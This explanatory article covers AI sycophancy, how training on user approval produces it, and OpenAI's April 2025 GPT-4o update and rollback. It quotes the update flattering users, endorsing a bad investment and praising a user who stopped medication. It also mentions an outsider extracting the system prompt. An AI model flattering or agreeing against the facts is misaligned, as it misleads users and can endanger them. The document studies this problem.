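# The 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the commercial incentives for agreeable AI models

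## What sycophancy is and how a chat model learns to please

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. People ask these assistants for facts and for advice, such as whether an essay is ready to hand in, who was right in a quarrel, or whether a business plan will work. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts or sound judgment support. It drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users. The episode raised the question of whether companies that sell AI advice do better by pleasing their customers or by telling them things they would rather not hear.

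A human sycophant flatters for personal gain, a motive that doesn't fit a language model well. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces sycophancy in models to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices. Most researchers now use the word to describe a pattern in a model's answers, without implying a motive. Any gain from the flattery goes to the company that trains and sells the model.

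### Politeness, warmth, personalisation and error

Sycophancy differs from politeness in that it changes the judgment an answer gives, not just how the answer delivers it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who complains that an advisor is overreacting and that a paper's introduction is already clear enough for a top conference. One answer credits the introduction with several strengths, then suggests checking whether it motivates the problem and anticipates reviewers' concerns. Another says that the advisor is probably too cautious and that revision would waste time. Both answers are friendly, but the second is sycophantic because it treats an open question as settled when nothing in the exchange supports doing so.

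Warmth is harder to separate from sycophancy. Suppose a user writes that her sister has not called for a month and that she feels hurt. Replying "That sounds painful" is warm without being inaccurate. Telling her that her sister is selfish, after hearing only one side of the story, is sycophantic. The distinction is clear in principle, but the two tend to occur together. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training models to be warm and empathetic also made them substantially more sycophantic.

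Personalisation means fitting the answer to the person, for example by explaining a mortgage in simpler words to a first-time buyer. A model is sycophantic if it tells landlords that rent control fails and tenants that it works, on the same evidence. Researchers sometimes fail to separate the two. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that one common test checks whether a model's answers change when it is given a description of the user, so legitimate tailoring may be counted as sycophancy.

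A model's error is sycophantic when the model makes it to agree with the user. For example, a model might correctly name Paris as the capital of France, then switch to Nice because a user insists. A model that names Nice regardless of the user's views is simply mistaken. To separate the two, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. Changing an answer in response to new evidence is ordinary correction. Du and colleagues note that a sycophantic answer can also be true, since a model can flatter by dwelling on real strengths and leaving out faults.

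Li and colleagues turn these distinctions into a rule with three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the answer must shift toward that cue; and the shift must make the answer's judgment worse, for instance by dropping a needed caveat or accepting a doubtful premise. In a pilot, three people applied the rule to 48 items. Their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the rule is usable but still depends a good deal on individual judgment. They agreed least, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue.

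### Social sycophancy and the dispute over definitions

According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the earliest tests of sycophancy measured how often a model repeated the answer a user preferred. This works well for questions about capitals or sums, but much of the advice people seek can't be checked against a plain fact. That is often the case with social sycophancy, which is sycophancy about a person's actions and self-image.

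*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "social sycophancy", building on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the favourable self-image that people try to maintain when dealing with others. The paper defines a model as socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding a correction the user needs. In the paper's opening example, a user asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable". A person replied that the park had no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home.

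Cheng and colleagues compared eight models with people who had answered the same open-ended questions, which had no right answers to mark against. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, against 22% for the humans, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, against 60%. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. When the top comment blamed the poster, the models still cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average. The size of these gaps depends on which humans the models are compared with. Strangers on a forum are probably blunter than a friend or a counsellor would be, and Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human answers to the open-ended questions as the correct ones.

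*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes later versions of their test, which measure validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing, and moral sycophancy (taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is). Moral sycophancy gives the firmest evidence, because a model contradicts itself if it sides with both parties in the same conflict. Indirectness gives the weakest evidence, because a hedged suggestion may be evasive or merely tactful. Under Li and colleagues' rule, hedging counts as sycophancy only if it keeps the user from learning something they needed to know.

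Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but one expert's ratings poorly predicted another's. Abandoning a correct answer under pushback received the highest score, and unwarranted praise scored 1.74. Subtler ways of deferring to a person, such as through tone or silence about faults, averaged 0.14, close to neutral.

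A narrow definition of sycophancy, based on factual accuracy, gives different laboratories something they can measure in the same way. Those who favour a broad definition reply that a model can badly mislead a user without stating a falsehood. The choice of definition affects how models rank. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval, which tests whether models give up factual answers when a user objects, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered, while the test by Cheng and colleagues ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* treats even agreement and praise as separate behaviours inside the model, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) argues that researchers have measured explicit praise far less than its prominence would suggest. A vendor's statement that it has reduced sycophancy therefore means little unless the vendor names the behaviour. The broad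 definition is more useful for studying commercial incentives because it includes praise, which users can't check as easily as factual claims.

Batzner and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that sycophancy is about winning human approval, yet none of the measures they reviewed recorded how people perceive the answers. Without such evidence, they would prefer a term like "agreeableness bias". Researchers have since begun to collect it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a questionnaire for rating conversations and finds that people respond well to a model's excitement but not to obsequiousness. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) has people do writing and discussion tasks with assistants set to different levels of sycophancy. This work matters for predicting what customers will buy. But perception is an imperfect test of whether an answer is sycophantic, because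 flattery works best on people who do not notice it.

### How post-training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. At that stage it can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it does not consistently answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence for ChatGPT.

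The developer first gathers a broad set of prompts with responses written by people or existing AI models, then adjusts the new model until it produces similar text. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning. Even this early step can affect the model's tone. If the examples usually open by complimenting the question, the model will tend to do the same.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and the developer's system scores them. The system then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's guidelines, and whether users like it.

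The weights on those signals matter as much as the signals. In an invented example, a user wants to leave a job and open a café. A frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the developer adds the scores with a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If only the weights change, to 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.60. Training repeats this comparison over many prompts. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training pushes the model toward high-reward answers and away from its starting behaviour. Under strong pressure, even a small bias in the rewards can become a habit.

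Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes its aims in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". The Decoder quoted the February 2025 version's aim that a model should act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update about two months later. A written aim changes a model's behavior only to the extent that the training examples, rewards and pre-release tests reflect it.

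### Where human judgment enters

The oldest way a chat model learns to please is through hired raters. A developer pays people to read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, then trains a separate model to predict their choices. That second model can score far more answers than any staff could read. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's choices between answers. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that RLHF or similar preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. Of the 106 experts, 47 had written papers in the review, so the figure shows what informed researchers believe more than it proves the cause. Raters usually follow written instructions, which can tell them to check facts and mark down flattery, and they have no personal stake in the user's plans.

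Users also supply judgments, at lower cost. A typical chat product has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and sometimes it shows users two answers to their question so they can pick the better one. OpenAI regards a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something went wrong, but concedes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. A thumbs-up is ambiguous because people click it both for answers that solved their problem and for answers that made them feel clever.

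User approval can also affect whether a developer releases a model after training. In an A/B test, the developer gives some users the new version, keeps others on the old one, and compares how the two groups behave. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Return rates are one measure of use. They give the share of users who come back within a day or a week, and makers of consumer apps commonly treat them as a measure of success. An A/B test does not retrain the model, but it helps the developer decide which version to release. A preference for agreeable answers can therefore influence the released model twice, first through the rewards in training and then through the choice between finished versions.

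A user may click thumbs-up within seconds of reading and return within days, but the café may take a year to fail. All of these measures therefore come too early to show how the advice turned out, though a developer could ask users later.

### The user, the payer and the people affected

The user who asks a chat model a question may not be the person or organization that pays for it. Bad advice may also harm someone other than the user or the payer.

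Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, distinguishes operators, who build products on the model, from users, who talk to it. The operator and user can be the same person or different parties. The document also recognises third parties, whose interests the model should weigh even though it does not act on their behalf. These categories concern instructions and interests, not who pays, which more directly affects what a vendor has reason to build.

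A private subscriber is usually the person who pays for the model, asks the question and bears the result. If a subscriber asks for a marathon training plan and the plan is bad, the subscriber is the one who ends up with an injured knee. Such a customer has good reason to want frank advice, though they may not welcome it when they read it. These roles overlap less when the question concerns a quarrel, because the other party bears part of the result. They overlap even less on a free account, where the vendor or an advertiser covers the cost.

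In a firm, different people may choose the assistant, use it and bear the losses when its advice is bad. A purchasing department may choose it on price, security and how much the staff like it. A product manager who asks it whether a launch plan is sound may like it because it praised the plan. If the launch fails, the loss falls on owners, colleagues and customers. The firm as a whole still pays for the service and loses the money, so it has a motive to look for candour, provided somebody can trace the loss back to the advice.

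Business buyers can also shape a model's answers through the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Many vendors let buyers write their own, and they can use it to request blunt criticism or steady encouragement. Pleasing the buyer is then different from pleasing the user. For example, an assistant that steers a bank's customers toward the bank's own products serves the bank without flattering the customers.

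In a government office, the people who pay for a model, choose it, use it and are affected by it can be even more separate. Suppose a benefits agency buys an assistant for its caseworkers, with taxpayers funding it and senior officials picking the supplier. A caseworker asks, in a way that shows doubt, whether a claimant had a good enough reason for missing an appointment. If the model agrees with the caseworker, the claimant loses the payment. The claimant did not choose the model, does not see the conversation and cannot take the claim to a competing agency. The officials who renew the contract hear from caseworkers who found the assistant agreeable, and may themselves like a tool that supports a policy they have announced. An appeal might expose the mistake months later, but the tribunal that hears it had no part in buying the software.

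## The April 2025 update and its withdrawal

Users began to complain almost as soon as OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The evidence comes from two OpenAI posts, users' published screenshots, and New York Times interviews with employees later that year. These sources broadly agree on the dates but differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff had recognised the model's sycophancy before the release.

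### The release

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI said it had adjusted when GPT-4o saves memories, improved its problem-solving in science and mathematics, and made "subtle changes to the way it responds". The notes contained nothing about praise or agreement. OpenAI later conceded that it had told users too little. It had not announced the update more prominently because it expected the update to be fairly subtle.

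Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. In another post, which PC Gamer (2025) reproduced with the date 25 April, the day the rollout finished, he agreed that the model "glazes too much" (slang for heaping praise on someone) and promised a fix. OpenAI said that it spent the next two days watching early use and user feedback, and that by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended.

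### What the updated model told people

The best-known example came from a Reddit user who asked about a plan to sell, literally, "shit on a stick". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted much of the reply, in which ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and credited the user with having thought through production, safety and marketing. ChatGPT also suggested putting $30,000 into the venture (VentureBeat, 2025). That advice makes the reply sycophantic and not just effusive, because it endorses an investment that almost any adviser would question.

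In a harmless case of social sycophancy, another user described steering a runaway trolley away from a toaster and killing three cows and two cats instead. This was a joke version of the thought experiment in which a person must choose whom a trolley kills. According to CNN (2025), ChatGPT replied that the user had made a clear choice that was not "wrong" but "revealing".

In a third, dangerous exchange, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and had gone through a "spiritual awakening journey". ChatGPT answered "I am so proud of you" and said it honoured the journey. Stopping some prescribed drugs abruptly can cause withdrawal or a relapse, so a careful answer would have asked which drug it was and urged the user to speak to the prescriber. The BBC's Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on this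 case.

Several outlets also quoted a message in which the writer described stopping medication, leaving their family and believing that relatives were sending radio signals through the walls. VentureBeat identified it as an example prompt from an X account that often criticises AI. According to an account carried by Techyes, an editor at the Verge entered the same text and got a more measured reply. The original screenshot could still be genuine, because a chat model's wording is partly random and can also change with stored memories or a user's own instructions. Since answers vary and people tend to post the most extreme ones, the screenshots can't show how often the model gave its worst answers.

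An example from ordinary use better shows what most people probably encountered. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) described asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. It called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the compliments until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her an idea was second-rate.

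In its 2 May post, OpenAI acknowledged that the update had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happened.

### The prompt change and the rollback

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which a vendor can do within hours because it does not require retraining the model. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote on X that the system message used at launch had "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found an "antidote".

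OpenAI did not publish the prompt, but an outsider known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing it, both before and after the change. Willison (2025) compared the two versions. In the old one, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". In the new one, OpenAI told it to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

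OpenAI confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe did not cause the episode, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. Willison added a correction with both points, having first concluded from the comparison that this one careless sentence was to blame. The new wording was a stopgap while OpenAI replaced the model. The decision to replace the model is also evidence against Willison's first explanation, since a fault in the prompt alone would have needed only a new prompt.

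Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, explained at the time why a prompt could not fix the sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), he said that once a company has trained a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and no one can simply switch it off. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, similarly told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt a tool for something like disagreeing gracefully. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also told Goldman that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid obvious flattery.

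OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable while it switched versions. Free users got the earlier version first, and Altman said on Tuesday 29 April that paying users would follow later that day. Press accounts differ on how long the update lasted because they count from different dates. PC Gamer put it at 48 hours and CNN at four days. According to OpenAI's dates, the last users received the update on Friday and lost it on Tuesday.

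OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that same Tuesday. The company blamed itself for focusing "too much on short-term feedback" and for not accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not explain how a model with such a visible fault had passed its tests until it addressed that question in its longer post of 2 May.

### How the update passed OpenAI's review

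OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. Staff then put the combined model through the company's usual checks before release. The account of those checks below comes from OpenAI.

The first checks were offline evaluations, which are sets of prompts that staff run through a model before any user sees it. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, even on the tests of behaviour. OpenAI later concluded that these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

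A sycophantic model can still do well on such tests. A typical mathematics problem doesn't indicate what the user believes, so the model has no opinion to agree with and just solves the problem. A test for sycophancy needs a user with something at stake, such as a student who is proud of a mistaken proof, and a marking scheme that deducts points for praising the proof.

The safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. The user who stopped taking medication meant no harm and was the one in danger. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, which makes this gap harder to explain, but it did not report the updated model's scores on those tests. One possible reason for the gap is that the user announced a decision instead of asking a health question.

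OpenAI had other tests for false statements and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a release. It reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and risky new product features. An update the company considered subtle would not clearly have qualified for red teaming.

None of OpenAI's tests before deployment measured sycophancy directly. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring users and users relying on them emotionally, but the company had not made that work part of its release process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec already included an instruction to avoid it. Adler told Goldman that he found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose behaviour so clearly departed from the company's stated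 aims.

In the next check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said that the updated model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The check produced impressions but no measurements, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that its process for reviewing general behaviour was less formal than its process for safety risks.

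Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who appeared to like the new model. OpenAI later wrote that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox quoted by Fortune, guessed that the update failed for the same reason as New Coke. In 1985 Coca-Cola introduced a sweeter recipe that had beaten the old one in taste tests, then brought the old one back within months after customers objected. People may prefer the sweeter drink when they compare sips but not want a whole can. Piper suggested that flattery, similarly, probably wins side-by-side comparisons of answers, but that users come to hate it when it is in every answer.

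The other reason is that the company used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a new reward signal in training and to judge the update in the A/B test. The good test result therefore showed that the training had worked as designed, but it was weak evidence that the answers were better. An independent measure, such as expert marking of a sample of conversations, could have given the company better evidence.

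OpenAI had found user approval hard to interpret before. In its August 2024 release notes, it announced a GPT-4o update that users "tend to prefer" and admitted it could not yet describe exactly how the model's responses had changed.

Before the launch, OpenAI had good scores and a favourable user trial, but some expert testers were uneasy. In its 2 May post, OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

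Franzen (2025), in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, asked why a company would employ expert testers if it did not give their judgment more weight than the crowd's. His headline is fair, since OpenAI knew of the concerns and released the model anyway, but it may suggest a sharper warning than the one OpenAI described. According to the company, the testers sensed that something was wrong with the model but had not identified what it was.

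Users identified the sycophancy within days. Participants in the A/B test could send OpenAI their ratings, but after the release people could compare screenshots and test whether the model would praise absurd ideas too. The flattery was also crude, which made it easier to notice. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". If he is right, users might have missed a subtler version, and the existing tests would have been no more likely to catch it.

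### What employees told the New York Times

In November 2025 the New York Times published a fuller account of the decision, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, while others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

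In the Times's account, engineers produced many candidate versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the company treated return rates as an important measure of success. OpenAI itself had written only that users liked the model and that its A/B tests look at "usage patterns".

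This detail also bears on Piper's guess. If constant flattery had quickly put people off, the test group should have returned less often, but it returned more. The trial may have been too short for the annoyance to build up. Many users may also never have minded, and those who complained on X and Reddit may have been unlike the average user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them OpenAI's "most vocal" users.

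The Times's account of the internal warning is also more specific than OpenAI's. A member of the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off and was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, or if the testers' reports mentioned only tone while their messages to one another went further. In OpenAI's account, the company had to weigh a vague unease against clear numbers, but if the employees are right, specialists had already identified the problem and the company released the model anyway. In that case, a dedicated test might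 have made less difference than OpenAI suggested.

The Times published its account after OpenAI had begun to face wrongful-death lawsuits. By then, staff had reason to recall having warned of the problem, and the company had reason to describe any warning as vague. Still, three people independently remembered a Slack channel, which is fairly strong evidence that it existed, since a channel is easier to remember than the tone of a meeting. It is less clear what people wrote in it, or whether those who approved the launch had read it.

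The Times reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update and that performance metrics outweighed the vibe check in the final decision, but it does not say who made that decision. OpenAI's post uses "we" throughout.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also point out that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, three years before the update. Some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI did not have one. According to the Times, OpenAI was already working on such tests, and it mainly concluded from the episode that it needed them urgently. Methods for testing sycophancy therefore existed, but OpenAI released the update before its own tests were ready.

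### An early diagnosis and a partial reversal

OpenAI's explanation changed between its two posts. On 29 April it blamed short-term feedback. On 2 May it wrote that each of the changes in the update may have contributed, and that in combination they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, and that memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The company called this explanation its "early assessment", and the post still carried that label in September 2026.

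The Times reported a simpler explanation. It said that on Monday 28 April teams met in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, examined what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This account is the closest thing to a later revision of the diagnosis, but it describes work done before OpenAI published its more cautious version, and the reporters may have simplified what they heard.

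All three explanations attribute the fault partly to user approval, so it is reasonably certain that approval contributed. It is uncertain how much it contributed compared with memory, the newer data or the interaction between them. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and comparing the results, but it described no such experiment in either post.

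The accounts also differ on what users got back. OpenAI said that the restored version had "more balanced behavior". In a small test after the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It first offered a metaphorical sense of the idea, then said that no evidence supported it literally. According to the Times, however, the restored version was GG, the staff's name for a version released in late March, which had a milder form of the same problem. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the Times counts GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

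Some warning signs predated the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the messages to senior staff and asked them to investigate. OpenAI did not release GG until 27 March, so some of those emails may well have been about an even earlier version. The rollback removed the most obviously sycophantic version, but it returned users to a model from the period when OpenAI's leaders had first begun to notice a problem.

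## How training on user approval produces agreement

OpenAI and the employees who spoke to the New York Times agreed that training on user ratings helped make the April update sycophantic. A single thumbs-up carries little information, and most people who click it are probably not asking for flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how such weak preferences can still change a model's behaviour. The paper focuses on agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, but its central theorem applies to any behaviour that someone can score, including praise.

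### How a reward reshapes a model's answers

For any prompt, a language model gives each possible answer a probability. Shapira and colleagues call the probabilities before reinforcement learning the base policy. Developers usually keep the model fairly close to its base policy during training, because a model trained on reward alone can drift into text that scores well but isn't helpful. The standard method is therefore to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty shrinks as a number called β grows, so a larger β means stronger optimisation pressure.

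This trade-off has an exact solution. For an answer with reward r,

new probability = base probability × exp(βr) ÷ Z

Here exp(βr) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power βr. Z is the average of exp(βr) under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If β is 5 and one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's becomes 2.7 times what it was before.

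The theorem follows from this formula. Score each answer 1 if it agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, so that the average score is the rate of agreement. Training changes that rate by

Cov(agreement, exp(βr)) ÷ Z

Since Z is always positive, agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones under the base policy. Agreement can rise even if the developer does not intend to reward it. If raters like an encouraging tone, and encouraging answers usually agree with the user, training will increase both.

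When the optimisation pressure is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher mean reward. Under strong pressure, the mean predicts the result poorly because exponential weights favour very high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while 19 corrections in 20 earn 0 and the twentieth, an unusually good one, earns 3. At β = 1, the average weight is 2.7 for agreeing answers and 2.0 for corrections, so agreement rises. At β = 3, the averages are about 20 and 406, and agreement nearly disappears. Rare but very popular flattery could instead make agreement rise under strong pressure. A developer who tests a new reward with a short, gentle training run may therefore learn little about what a longer one will do.

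The size of the change also depends on how much the base policy's answers vary between agreeing and disagreeing with the user. If a model never agrees that two and two make five, training has no such answer to reinforce. Its answers probably vary much more when it gives advice about a quarrel or a business plan, so a biased reward can change them more. All of this describes ideal training, which real methods only approximate.

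### How raters' preferences enter the reward

In RLHF, developers commonly fit reward scores so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Equal scores predict an even split. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its score is about 0.4 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40.

Only pairs that compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one can tilt the reward toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the scores can fit the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get the higher mean reward if and only if the average of these logarithms is above zero. If the fit is imperfect, the raters' bias has to exceed a margin that grows with the error.

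When the reward reflects the average log-odds of raters' choices, near-unanimous rejection of the worst flattery can offset a mild, widespread preference for agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the choices, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction.

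The best-known evidence that raters tend to favor agreement is Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from one of the company's datasets of human choices. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effects were modest, with no single feature shifting the probability by more than about 6%, and raters also favored truthfulness.

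Sharma and colleagues also optimised answers against the preference model used to predict human choices in Claude 2's training. As they optimised more strongly, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell. They concluded that human preferences were likely one of several causes of sycophancy.

Later work has made that cause look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, reanalyzed the Anthropic data along with two other datasets. Unlike the earlier analysis, it separated agreement with sound claims from agreement with unsound ones. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from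 five countries.

In the Anthropic data, the gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Sharma and colleagues may therefore have partly detected approval of agreeing with users who were right. Even so, a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree in general.

### What tests of reward models found

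Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They used general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher mean reward. The factual answers scored higher on the rest, so a developer who looked only at the average over all prompts could miss the problem.

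The researchers then applied the simplest form of optimisation pressure, best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. This involves no retraining, and a larger N means stronger pressure. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more than it had before that training.

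The 30 to 40% figure is rough. The reward models had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, while commercial developers often use much larger private ones. The agreeing answers came from a model instructed to support the user, so their higher scores may partly reflect an encouraging style. Some of the prompts barely contain a false belief, such as one in which the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue. The best-of-N result is firmer because the model wrote those answers without instructions to support the user, and the direction of the reward still predicted how its behaviour would shift.

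### A worked example

An invented example shows why the weight on user ratings can matter so much. Suppose many users believe antibiotics will cure a cold, and the base policy agrees with them 30% of the time. The developer trains with β = 5 and two reward signals. The primary signal scores answers that correct the user 0.4 higher than answers that agree. The thumbs signal, learned from users' clicks, scores answers that agree 0.8 higher. The developer puts weight w on the thumbs signal and 1 − w on the primary signal.

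The reward gap in favour of agreement is then 0.8w − 0.4(1 − w), or 1.2w − 0.4. If the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees with the user or corrects them, training multiplies the initial 30-to-70 odds of agreement by exp(5 × gap).

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Reward gap for agreement | Odds multiplied by | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 16% |
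| 0.4 | +0.08 | 1.49 | 39% |
| 0.6 | +0.32 | 4.95 | 68% |

The gap changes sign at w = 1/3, where agreement stays at 30%. Training makes the model correct users more often than before if w is lower, and less often if w is higher.

The example shows what OpenAI may have meant when it wrote that the update had weakened its primary reward signal. In the table, the primary signal favours correction by the same 0.4 in every row, and it loses influence only because the developer gives part of the total weight to other signals.

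A developer may also miss the change at first, because at w = 0.2 the combined reward still favours correction and the model agrees less than the base policy did. But users never used the base policy, so they compare the new model with the previous release. If that release had w = 0, agreement has risen from 5% to 16%.

The arithmetic also shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do harm together, as OpenAI suspected. If two separate training changes each shift the gap by 0.24, the same amount as moving from w = 0 to w = 0.2, either one alone raises agreement from 5% to 16%, which a test might not flag. Together they shift the gap by 0.48 and raise agreement to 39%.

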